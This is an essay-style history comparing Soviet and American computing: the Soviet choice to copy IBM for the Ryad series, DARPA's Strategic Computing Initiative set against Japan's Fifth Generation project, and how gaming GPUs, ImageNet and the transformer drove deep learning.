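Sergei Lebedev, an electrical engineer who had worked on tank guns during the war, began the first Soviet electronic computer, MESM, in Kyiv in 1948. He had heard about American computer projects. According to the blogger vak (2024), the main computing institute in Moscow was then building mechanical analogue machines because its director, a general, did not expect reliable electronic computers soon.

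Lebedev moved to Moscow and designed BESM, a computer meant to carry out 10,000 operations a second. For its memory he needed cathode-ray tubes, like those in Whirlwind. The ministry that controlled the supply was building a rival computer, Strela, and kept all the tubes for it. Lebedev had to store bits as pulses of sound in tubes of mercury instead, which slowed BESM to about Strela's 2,000 operations a second. *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010) recounts that the ministry released the cathode-ray tubes only around the end of 1954, after a commission judged BESM the more promising machine. BESM then averaged 8,000 operations a second and was the fastest computer in Europe.

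| Soviet computer | Date | Operations a second | American computer | Date | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESM | 1951 | about 50 | UNIVAC | 1951 | about 1,900 |
| Strela | 1953 | 2,000 | IBM 701 | 1952 | about 16,000 |
| BESM, with cathode-ray tubes | 1955 | 8,000 | IBM 704 | 1955 | about 12,000 |
| M-40, for missile defence | 1958 | 40,000 | SAGE computer | 1958 | 75,000 |
| BESM-6 | 1967 | about 1 million | CDC 6600 | 1964 | up to 3 million |

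These speeds are only roughly comparable. A single BESM instruction fetched two numbers, combined them and stored the result. The IBM 704 needed three instructions to do the same, so those two machines were probably about equally fast.

The M-40 controlled an experimental system that destroyed a ballistic missile's warhead in flight in March 1961, more than a year before the first comparable American success. Shilov, in *The Development of Computing in the USSR in Comparison with the USA*, argues that once scientists had convinced the leadership that nuclear weapons and missile defence required computers, the country found the resources to match the United States in those areas. This may overstate the Soviet achievement. Leese cites a 1972 American intelligence estimate that the Soviet missile-warning network had negligible capability.

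There were hardly any machines for other uses. A classified Soviet review of 1955 listed 4 computers in the Soviet Union and 2,284 in the United States, of which 170 were large or medium-sized. When the Academy of Sciences opened its first computing centre that year, with one BESM and one Strela, demand was so great that the prime minister drew up the weekly timetable himself.

### The decision to copy IBM

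Most Soviet computer models could not run one another's programs, while the computers in IBM's System/360 family, small and large, could all run the same ones. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, warned the leadership that the United States produced 22 times as many computers, with 65 times the total computing power. On those figures, the average new Soviet machine had about a third of the power of an American one.

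On 30 December 1967 the government ordered a compatible family of Soviet computers, later called the Unified System or Ryad. Many historians have treated this decree as the end of independent Soviet computing. Its text became available in 2025, and *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) reports that the decree also called for a large expansion at home. The plan was for 24,300 computers and 40 new factories by 1975, and existing Soviet models were to stay in production.

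Officials argued for two more years over which foreign design to follow, if any. Supporters of System/360 mainly wanted its software. Vladimir Levin, who led the pilot project, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that nobody in the country had seriously tried to write a comparable operating system. An exact copy of IBM's hardware could run IBM's programs, and Soviet bookshops already sold translated IBM manuals. The design was also proven in production, and the CIA judged in *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) that this mattered even more to Soviet planners than the software.

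Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, and Bashir Rameev, who designed the Ural computers, objected to copying in October 1967. They wrote that the Soviet Union would be building the computers of the 1970s to the standards of the early 1960s, and that its own designers would lose the chance to apply what they had learned. Rameev had already produced a family of compatible computers, though it had little software. Lebedev also opposed copying and predicted that it would ruin the Soviet computer industry.

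By 1969 Lebedev and Rameev favoured a partnership with the British company ICL, which offered full documentation, training and joint work on the next generation of machines. The American embargo prevented IBM from offering any of this. At the deciding meeting in December 1969, the project's chief designer replied that changing direction would delay the project by at least a year and a half, and that East Germany had already gone too far with the IBM design to start again. Malinovsky considers the choice of IBM a disaster. Levin thinks it mattered little, because ICL's computers closely resembled System/360 anyway. If Levin is right, choosing ICL would have done less to keep Soviet designs independent, but ICL could still have given Soviet programmers technical help, which they soon needed.

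### What copying achieved

In 1971 factories completed only 5 of the 20 planned machines of the first Soviet model. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2026), in *Production of Computing Technology in USSR*, found that the model cost one and a half times as much as the Minsk-32, an older, faster Soviet computer. The ministry delivered machines without software, and six delivered to one group of customers in 1972 stood idle.

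IBM's software was also harder to transfer than its supporters had hoped. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's, so engineers had to rewrite the microprograms, the built-in steps that carry out each instruction. Western experts cited by the CIA judged that copying the operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them.

Rameev later matched the Soviet models still in use at the start of 1989 with IBM models of similar nominal speed. The table shows some of his results.

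| Soviet model | First produced | IBM equivalent | First produced | Number in use, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1022 | 1974 | 360/50 | 1965 | 3,396 |
| ES-1033 | 1975 | 370/145 | 1971 | 1,405 |
| ES-1035 | 1977 | 370/138 | 1976 | 1,872 |
| ES-1061 | 1980 | 370/158 | 1973 | 400 |
| ES-1066 and ES-1086 | 1984 | 3033 | 1980 | 43 |

Across his full list of matches, the Soviet version appeared on average a little over five years after IBM's. That average understates the gap because it ignores reliability and software. The gap was also wider for the computers in use. More than half of the 13,613 general-purpose computers in the country dated from before 1971 or matched an IBM model from 1973 or earlier. The CIA had put the Soviet lag at about seven years in the mid-1970s, and in 1980 it predicted roughly that.

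Copying cannot be the original reason the Soviet Union was behind, because the 22-fold gap in output existed before the first copy left the factory. But copying probably made it harder to catch up, and it made some lag unavoidable, since a country that copies finished products has to wait for them to appear.

### Money, ministries and chips

By mid-1969, the Soviet government had cut the money for its planned new computer factories to little more than a third of what it had promised. Bodrova and her colleagues think it moved funds to the new oil and gas fields of western Siberia. Both superpowers spent heavily on weapons, but their spending was not really alike, because the Soviet leadership did not give computers in general the same priority.

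Several ministries made computers, and they competed for supplies and favour instead of customers. Anatoly Kitov, an army colonel and computing pioneer, complained to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in 1967 of "unhealthy hidden competition between ministries". BESM had run at less than half its full speed for well over a year because of the withheld memory tubes. An American firm could also refuse to help a rival, but the rival could usually buy parts elsewhere.

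Soviet factories also had little reason to care whether a computer was useful. In 1971 the industry reported 114 percent of its planned output by value, although it failed to deliver the new machines that year. Much of the excess came from factories selling parts to others in the same ministry. Customers were often no more demanding. Levin remembers that few organisations in the mid-1960s could name a problem they urgently needed a computer to solve.

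Secrecy kept military work away from civilians. The bureau that designed Strela gave its engineers numbered, sealed notebooks and collected them every evening. In 1959 Kitov proposed letting civilian planners use the army's computers. The military rejected the idea and dismissed him as head of its computing centre, and he lost his party membership. Around then, MIT was licensing Whirlwind's core memory to any company that would pay.

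A better computer design could not fix the problems with chips. The electronics ministry delivered them six to eight months late for the first Unified System machines, at prices far above those on the world market. Low production volume was probably part of the reason. Suppose total chip output differed 22-fold, as computer output did, though this is a guess. That is about four and a half doublings, and if costs fall 25 percent with each doubling, the smaller producer pays about 3.6 times as much per chip.

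Central planning alone does not explain the poor quality of the Soviet machines. Poland and East Germany also had planned economies and built computers to the same basic design. Poland's ES-1032 was much better than its Soviet counterparts, and the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* attributes the difference to the quality of its components. East Germany's ES-1040 could run an unmodified IBM operating system.

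### Western export controls

From the late 1940s the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Its list covered more than 500 items, including computers. In 1974 the United States loosened the limits on computer speed but demanded safeguards after the sale. Western inspectors based in the Soviet Union could check how buyers used a machine and reduce its power if it exceeded the agreed limit.

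These controls did little to protect IBM's designs. The CIA concluded that IBM's technical documents, both public and confidential, had helped Soviet engineers more than studying IBM machines had. Manufacturing skill was much harder to copy from paper. In 1976, an American panel recommended that controls focus on such know-how instead of finished goods.

Spying made up for some of what the bloc could not buy. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used records of East German informants from 1970 to 1989 to estimate the economic value of industrial espionage. They found that without it, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War. The gains were largest in industries already close to the West German level, which suggests that stolen knowledge is most useful to people who could nearly have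 produced it themselves. The estimate covers the whole economy, so it does not show how much spying helped computing.

Military competition gave the Soviet Union a reason to build computers, but it also led the West to impose the controls to hold Soviet computing back.

### OGAS, the network that ministries would not share

By 1964 Glushkov had designed a national computer network, later called OGAS, to help run the planned economy. A centre in Moscow would connect over existing telephone lines to 200 regional centres and about 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Planners could then see each enterprise's output in near real time.

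The rivalry with the United States helped Glushkov's case. News of the ARPANET was one reason the Soviet government set up a commission on computers and management in 1969, according to Bodrova and Kalinov. Glushkov took the plan to the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970, according to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*. Brezhnev and the prime minister were absent, and the meeting left the project "neither fully rejected nor approved", as Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation* puts it. Ministries kept building separate systems for their own factories.

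Glushkov remembered the finance minister, the state planning committee and the statistical office as his main opponents. According to the MIT Press Bookstore's summary of his book, the historian Benjamin Peters blames OGAS's failure on unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. A shared network would have let each ministry's rivals see its figures. The ARPANET was far less of a threat because its users only had to share computers. OGAS was also much more ambitious, and even with full support it might have failed for lack of reliable machines.

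### What the comparison isolates

The clearest comparison is between military and civilian computing inside the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers, who often worked on both, built an advanced computer for missile defence while universities and factories waited years for ordinary machines. Rivalry was enough to get a few computers built for weapons, but it did not create the cheap components, software and demanding customers that general use required.

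Of the four test questions, the Soviet and American cases differ most on spread. Fear of the United States clearly led the Soviet Union to build military computers, and because civilian demand was so low, it probably brought the first Soviet computers forward by some years. But few of the benefits reached other users, and weapons work took up scarce parts and engineers.

This eventually hurt the armed forces too. In 1983 Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, told a former American official that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution. He said that modern weapons depended on computers, and that small children in America played with computers while some offices in his own ministry had none.

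The comparison has serious limits. The Soviet Union was poorer, had suffered far worse damage in the Second World War, and had no large punched-card industry like the one IBM grew out of. It also lacked both America's civilian buyers and its open exchange of ideas, so the comparison cannot show which of the two mattered more. Western Europe had both, but its military orders were smaller and its computer companies still fell behind IBM. Japan caught up despite very little military buying. Civilian demand therefore seems to have been necessary for a strong computer industry, while military demand most helped the country that was already ahead.

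## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the launch of the Strategic Computing Initiative

By the early 1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year civilian project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason like people. The four earlier generations used valves, transistors, simple chips and much denser chips. In 1983 American officials used the Japanese project to help persuade Congress to fund the Strategic Computing Initiative.

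### Logic programming and Japan's inference machines

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry and Japanese companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo in 1982. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. DARPA spent more than twice as much on Strategic Computing.

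ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* gives the aim as "knowledge information processing", which meant drawing conclusions from stored knowledge. The institute based both its software and its hardware on logic programming. In most programming languages, a programmer writes out the steps that the computer should follow. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out the steps. Here is a small program about roads:

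- A road leads from Ash to Birch.
- A road leads from Birch to Cedar.
- You can get from X to Y if a road leads from X to Y.
- You can get from X to Y if a road leads from X to Z and you can get from Z to Y.

Suppose a user asks whether you can get from Ash to Cedar. The computer finds no direct road, so it tries the last rule with Birch as Z. It then only has to show that you can get from Birch to Cedar. A road connects them, so the answer is yes. Each step of this kind is an inference. The same program can list every town you can reach from Ash.

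Larger problems have many more paths to try. If three roads lead onward from every town, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes of ten roads. Separate processors can explore different routes at the same time, which is why ICOT wanted parallel machines. But each additional road triples the number of routes, so 1,000 processors can search only about six roads further than one processor can in the same time (3⁶ is 729). A program also needs good ways of choosing which routes to try.

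ICOT started with single-processor machines, then moved to parallel ones. By 1992 its parallel inference machines had about 1,000 processors in total and ran some programs dozens to hundreds of times faster than one processor could. Its researchers used the machines for legal reasoning, automatic programming and genetic data analysis.

Foreign evaluators were divided. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the use of logic to design machines and software together, and the "enormous gains" from parallel processing. But Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, noted that most foreign researchers considered the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. Ordinary microprocessors had improved every year. If they double in speed every two years, a specialized machine that starts ten times faster and isn't improved loses its lead in less than seven years.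 Its makers can improve it, but they have far fewer sales to pay for the work.

Tick, who had worked at ICOT and sympathised with it, thought its less obvious success was training people. Engineers from rival companies worked together there, published their results and often earned doctorates.

### Why DARPA wanted a new programme

Robert Kahn, who had helped design the ARPANET, became director of DARPA's computing office in 1979. He believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were ready for rapid progress. He also wanted to restore the basic research that George Heilmeier had cut. The federal government had paid for about two thirds of American computing research in the 1950s, but by 1979 its share had fallen to 15 percent.

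Robert Cooper became DARPA's director in July 1981, after running a NASA space centre and working in industry. He asked his staff for ideas, and that autumn, just as Japan was announcing its project, Kahn proposed a large new computing programme. Kahn had already formed his views on the technology. The Japanese project helps explain how DARPA got the money, but not where the idea came from.

President Reagan's defence build-up made that money easier to find. Before leaving office, Jimmy Carter had recommended a $26.4 billion increase in the 1982 defence budget, and Reagan soon asked for another $32.6 billion. His administration wanted advanced weapons that the Soviet Union could not easily match.

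DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), argued that American forces relied on computers to fight larger armies, but that existing computers handled surprises badly. It described a radar used in a recent war that was supposed to track any aircraft. The attackers, who owned the same radar, approached in groups of four and suddenly split up in four directions. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it lost all four. Programmers back home needed several days to correct the fault. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt during the battle.

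### Japan as an argument in Washington

In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn used competition with Japan to justify the spending. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In his next draft, in May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main rival, but the research was still on chips, parallel computers and AI. Kahn was evidently adapting the justification to his audience more than designing the research around a particular rival.

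Congress worried more about Japan than the Reagan administration did. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford AI researcher whose work DARPA had long funded, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation* in 1983. They warned that Japan was about to take over AI as it had taken over other American inventions. Many computer scientists thought Feigenbaum was exaggerating, but he made a strong impression when he testified to Congress. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA director Robert Cooper that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was requesting $50 million for the first year of Strategic Computing, and Battista recommended substantially more.

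Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind the United States in computing and AI, and were taking the wrong approach. They still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper said later. Congress approved the Strategic Computing Initiative in December 1983.

Japan was an American ally, and the rivalry between the two countries was mainly economic. Americans feared losing markets to Japan, though the Pentagon also did not want to depend on Japanese chips. The rivalry with Japan made Congress more willing to spend money on computing. Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains why the defence budget was growing and why the Strategic Computing Initiative had to promise weapons.

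Economic rivalry produced similar efforts outside the Pentagon. In early 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer company Control Data, called together industry leaders, who formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) to share research on software, chip packaging, design tools and computer architecture. By 1985 MCC had 21 member companies and a research budget of almost $70 million, compared with the $95 million DARPA had planned for Strategic Computing that year. Britain's Alvey programme, which began in 1983, paid companies and universities to work together on similar technologies.

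MCC is fairly good evidence that American companies would have done some of this research without a military programme. But when Cooper toured the industry to discuss Kahn's proposal, he found little interest. Companies usually wanted results they could sell within three to five years, and several of MCC's founding members were wary of taking government money.

### Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timeline

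Kahn pictured the programme as a pyramid, in which each level supported the one above. From the bottom up, the levels were:

1. Infrastructure: computer networks, machines for researchers and a service for making experimental chips.
2. Chips: silicon, and gallium arsenide, which resists radiation better.
3. Architectures: mainly computers with many processors working in parallel.
4. AI: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists.
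5. Applications: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy.

Kahn favoured technology push, funding the lower levels and seeing what they made possible. He compared research to Lewis and Clark's expedition across the American West, since the explorers could not have said in advance what they would find. Cooper favoured demand pull, choosing a military application, setting a date for it and working back to the research it needed. He also thought Congress would not provide $600 million without specific products and deadlines. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of a history of the programme, describes the three applications as systems "intended to appeal to the military services".

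While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist known for simplifying chip design, rewrite the plan. Kahn found the new version inflammatory. He agreed to supply the timelines Cooper wanted, but only if the document named no authors. The plan appeared in October with both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's ten-year timelines.

The two approaches conflicted in practice. The vehicle's designers had to choose a computer years before the architecture researchers would know which of their machines worked. Waiting would make the designers miss their deadlines, while buying an existing computer would keep them on schedule but do little to advance the research. Relying on several new components also increased the risk of delay. Suppose the vehicle needs four, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of being ready on time. The chance that all four are ready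 is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent.

The budget suggests that Kahn's approach had more influence at the start. DARPA planned to spend $295 million from 1984 to 1986, but only $48 million, or 16 percent, on applications. It expected the applications share to grow later in the decade. In November 1984 Cooper moved the applications into a new office, separate from Kahn's, which made it harder for the two groups to work together.

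### The targets of the 1983 plan

The table compares some of the plan's targets with the technology of the time. For speech, the comparison is with Harpy, Carnegie Mellon's 1976 system.

| Area | Existing technology | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicle | A laboratory robot that computed for 15 minutes per metre | 50 km across country, at up to 60 km/h |
| The vehicle's navigation program | Expert systems with about 2,000 rules, applying 50–100 a second | 6,500 rules, applying 7,000 a second |
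| Most advanced expert systems | The same | 30,000 rules, applying 12,000 a second |
| Speech in moderate noise | 1,011 words, with an artificial grammar, in a quiet room | 10,000 words, from any speaker, with natural grammar, by 1992 |
| Speech in a cockpit | None given | 200 words, from any speaker, by 1989 |
| Computing speed for the vehicle's vision | Under 100 million operations a second on affordable machines | 1 trillion operations a second |

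At 60 km/h, the vehicle would cover almost 17 metres a second, so it would have to analyse each metre about 15,000 times faster than the laboratory robot did. It would also have to recognise roads, landmarks and obstacles outdoors, whereas the robot only had to find its way along corridors. The vehicle's computers had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

DARPA wrote that computer vision required machines a million times faster, but its own figures, from 100 million to 1 trillion operations a second, imply a speedup of about ten thousand times. It expected faster circuits to increase speed by only 20 to 30 percent a year. Over ten years that makes a computer 6 to 14 times faster, so nearly all the improvement had to come from parallel processing and specialised hardware.

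Kahn had already pointed out a difficulty with this in his May draft. Programmers can usually divide a large numerical calculation among processors before it starts. In an AI program, the next task often depends on the result of the last one, so the computer has to divide the work as it runs. Parallel machines were therefore likely to help scientific calculation sooner than AI.

### Objections in 1984 and 1985

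Severo Ornstein, who had worked with Kahn on the winning bid to build the ARPANET, became a leading critic of the programme. He belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed over fears of nuclear war. In an essay that Computers and People (1985) reprinted from Communications of the ACM, he, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman argued that every computer system, with or without AI, can respond appropriately to only a limited range of situations. They thought it dangerous to rely on such systems for decisions in battle, where the unexpected is common. In the radar example, AI might let the machine handle more tactics, but an enemy could still look for one its designers had not considered.

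They also objected that DARPA would steer computer science towards military goals instead of letting researchers choose their own. Critics had complained of the same distortion in earlier defence research, and Cooper's insistence on weapons gave the objection some force. But because most of the early money went to the lower levels of the pyramid, much of the research could also have civilian uses.

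The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) called DARPA "absolutely right" to use three specific applications to drive the research, but the board's members could not agree on how soon such systems would work. According to the report, a laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to respond, while a life-or-death military system might need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. The report also warned that collecting the rules from human experts could cost more than everything else combined.

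Two members of the task force were more sceptical. Robert Everett, who had helped build Whirlwind, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. He recommended powerful microcomputers instead, which were already improving because of commercial demand. DARPA's computer scientists mostly looked down on personal computers, but companies competing in that market soon spent far more on research than Strategic Computing did.

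*Strategic Computing at DARPA* (Stefik, 1985), published that July in *Communications of the ACM*, was more favourable. It judged the programme ambitious, perhaps too tightly scheduled and not clearly enough defined, but "basically sound".

### A feared rival on the wrong path

Kahn and Cooper were largely right about the Japanese hardware, which never became competitive. Their private opinion had little effect on funding because Congress was responding to the threat Feigenbaum described. American estimates of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s also led to higher spending, but officials believed those estimates. In 1983, the officials requesting money knew more about the Japanese project than most of the legislators voting on the request, and they benefited from not correcting them. A sharp rise in spending during a race is therefore poor evidence that the rival is close to succeeding.

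DARPA and ICOT both relied heavily on programs that reasoned with rules and on unusual parallel computers, and neither produced machine intelligence. These shared mistakes probably came from what AI researchers in both countries believed at the time. Fear of a rival can also lead a country to copy its mistakes, but DARPA did not simply follow Japan. Kahn had chosen his research areas before he had a Japanese project to copy, and DARPA backed several kinds of computer without committing itself to logic programming.

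DARPA would probably have spent more on computing even without the Japanese project, because Kahn's budget had been rising since 1979 and the defence budget was growing quickly. But the increase would probably have been smaller or later. The Japanese project gave Kahn's researchers no working design to learn from, whereas Soviet engineers had copied IBM machines that they knew worked. The extra money could therefore speed up computing only if the researchers' own ideas were good.

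## Graphics chips and deep learning: progress led by civilian markets

Strategic Computing relied heavily on programs that reasoned with hand-written rules, and it paid for research on computers with many processors working in parallel. Today's AI uses neural networks, which learn from examples. Researchers train them mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips. Companies first developed GPUs to draw video game graphics. Fear of a foreign military had little to do with the chips or with the main breakthroughs of 2012 and 2017, so both show how computing can advance when rivalry between states is weak.

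### Why a graphics chip suits a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. With three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ and weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the total is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

The unit then applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with 0, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers for a large set of examples.

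Drawing a three-dimensional scene takes the same arithmetic as running a neural network. When an object turns, the chip has to calculate a new position for each of the object's corners. If a corner was at (x, y, z), its new horizontal position is ax + by + cz, where a, b and c depend on the angle. A scene can have many thousands of corners, and the chip can calculate each one independently. Designers therefore fill a GPU with small arithmetic circuits that carry out the same instruction on different numbers. A neural network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, and a GPU can do many of them at once.

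Kahn's 1983 warning that AI programs would be hard to divide among processors applies much less to neural networks than to programs that reason with rules. Processors can compute the units within a layer at the same time, although they must compute the layers in order.

### From games to CUDA

Military money helped start computer graphics. ARPA funded graphics research at the University of Utah from the 1960s, and DARPA later supported the Stanford chip project that led to Silicon Graphics, a maker of graphics computers. By the late 1990s, however, gamers were paying for much of the progress, as NVIDIA and ATI competed to sell them faster graphics cards.

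Around 2001 these companies began letting game designers write small programs for the chip to run on every corner or pixel. Researchers soon used such programs for other calculations. According to NVIDIA, its GeForce FX 5900 Ultra card could do over 20 billion multiplications a second, while a 3 GHz Pentium 4, an ordinary processor of the time, could do about 6 billion at most.

But programmers had to store their numbers as images and write their calculations as drawing commands. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) presented an easier method, an extension of the C programming language that let a programmer name a collection of data and an operation to apply to all of it. The test programs ran up to seven times faster than versions for an ordinary processor.

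DARPA helped fund Brook, along with the US Department of Energy, ATI, IBM, NVIDIA and Sony (Hanrahan 2004, *Stream Programming Environments*). DARPA also had a wider programme on adaptable computers, and Mackenzie (2005) describes an attempt to run that programme's software on GPUs. But the chips already existed. Hanrahan noted that games and media drove the GPU market, and that every PC now came with a powerful parallel computer worth about $50.

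NVIDIA hired Ian Buck, Brook's lead author, and in November 2006 it announced CUDA, which let programmers write general-purpose programs for its chips in a version of C. The company built the necessary circuits into ordinary gaming cards, so people who bought the cards only to play games helped pay for the circuits. Even without DARPA, something like CUDA would probably have appeared within a year or two. Mackenzie reported in 2005 that GPU makers were already working on more general functions, and Microsoft researchers built a system similar to Brook that year. In August 2010, almost four years after CUDA was announced, DARPA chose NVIDIA to help design a new generation of supercomputers (Feldman 2010, *DARPA Sets Ubiquitous HPC Program in Motion*).

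### ImageNet and the transformer

ImageNet is a huge collection of photographs that a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li gathered from the web and paid online workers to label. From 2010 the team helped run a yearly contest in which entrants trained programs on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested the programs on new ones. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and the organisers counted an error if none was right.

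The winners' error rates were 28 percent in 2010 and 26 percent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used neural networks to cut the rate to 15.3 percent; the runner-up's rate was 26.2 percent. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes this result as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Their design, now called AlexNet, had eight layers and 60 million parameters, according to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024). Training one network took five to six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost roughly $500 each.

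Other researchers were close behind the Toronto team, and some were ahead on smaller problems. In 2011 a Swiss group used neural networks trained on GPUs to win a contest in recognising traffic signs. If the Toronto team had not competed in 2012, someone else would probably have had a similar result within a year or two.

The transformer, which eight researchers working at Google introduced in 2017, made language easier to process on GPUs. Earlier networks usually read a sentence one word at a time, so a 1,000-word text took 1,000 steps in order. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once. It represents each word by lists of numbers. To judge how relevant one word is to another, it multiplies matching numbers from their lists and adds up the products:

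q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + qₙkₙ.

A transformer scores how relevant the words in a text are to each other, turns these scores into percentages, and uses them to mix information from the relevant words. In "the dog slept because it was tired", a trained transformer can give "dog" a high score when it processes "it". A 1,000-word text requires a million such comparisons, but the chip doesn't have to do them in order. Google's researchers trained their larger translation model in three and a half days on eight NVIDIA chips. Most of today's chatbots use transformers.

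| Step | Date | Who mainly paid |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable graphics chips | About 2001 | Buyers of games and PCs |
| Brook | 2004 | DARPA, the Department of Energy and four companies |
| CUDA | 2006 | NVIDIA, out of its chip sales |
| ImageNet collection | 2009 | Universities, companies and the National Science Foundation |
| AlexNet | 2012 | The University of Toronto, Canadian research grants and companies |
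| Transformer | 2017 | Google |

### The perceptron and the lean years

The US Navy had funded neural networks much earlier. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, invented the perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort patterns by adjusting its weights. The Office of Naval Research was his main, and possibly only, funder.

The simplest perceptrons had a single layer of adjustable weights, so they could not solve some easy problems. Suppose a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output yes only when exactly one of them is 1. It outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. For either input alone to produce a yes, w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. For two 0s to produce a no, t must be at least 0. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are 1.

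A second layer solves this problem, but in the 1960s nobody had a good way to train one. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book on the perceptron's limits in 1969, partly because they thought research money spent on neural networks was wasted. Many researchers took the book as proof against all neural networks, though its proofs did not cover those with more layers.

ARPA strongly preferred symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate words and other symbols according to explicit rules. This preference mattered because ARPA provided, by one estimate, about three quarters of American AI funding from 1964 to 1974. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) acknowledged that the agency had largely abandoned neural networks for symbolic methods. The laboratories ARPA favoured also had much better access to computers.

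It is therefore fair to say that ARPA underfunded the approach that later worked, but less fair to say this of the armed forces as a whole. The Navy kept funding some of Rosenblatt's smaller projects, while the civilian National Science Foundation also did not give him the large sums he wanted. Marshall Yovits, who had managed his Navy funding, later said that a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

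Interest returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation. This method works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much to change each weight, so it can train several layers. In their paper, they thanked the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation. The foundation's money came from the sale of the System Development Corporation, which had written SAGE's software, so military money helped with this step too.

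DARPA responded to the new interest in neural networks more than it created it. A conference on the subject in San Diego drew 1,500 people in June 1987, four months before DARPA began its study. More than 100 companies were soon working on the technology, according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*. The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but DARPA initially committed $33 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported.

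In *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, an article written with DARPA's support, Alspector and Dietterich (2020) say the work continued for eight years and produced good results in recognising speech, sonar signals and military targets. DARPA also backed specialised neural-network chips, but ordinary digital chips improved so quickly that they overtook the specialised ones. Japan's inference machines had failed commercially for the same reason.

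In the 1990s many researchers turned from neural networks to other statistical methods with firmer mathematical foundations. Civilian money kept neural-network research going. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima had developed an early image-recognition network at the public broadcaster NHK. In the United States, AT&T paid for Yann LeCun's work on networks that read handwriting. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on American military funding. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a programme under him that brought together scattered neural-network researchers. DARPA started its own deep learning programme only in 2009, though it had already supported some of LeCun's work on robot vehicles.

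### How much sooner could deep learning have worked?

Alspector and Dietterich argue that earlier researchers could not train deep networks largely because they lacked the computing power. A rough calculation supports them. AlexNet needs about 0.7 billion multiplications to classify one photograph, and roughly three times as many to learn from it. The Toronto team went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, so training took around

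3 × 0.7 billion × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 230 quadrillion multiplications.

The table shows how long this would take on different machines. Except for the GTX 580 row, it assumes that the machines run at full speed and have enough memory, so the real times would be longer.

| Machine | Multiplications a second | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast workstation, 1990 | About 10 million | About 700 years |
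| Pentium 4, 2003 | 6 billion | 14 months |
| GeForce FX 5900 Ultra, 2003 | 20 billion | 4 months |
| Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 | About 480 billion, from the actual training time | 5–6 days |

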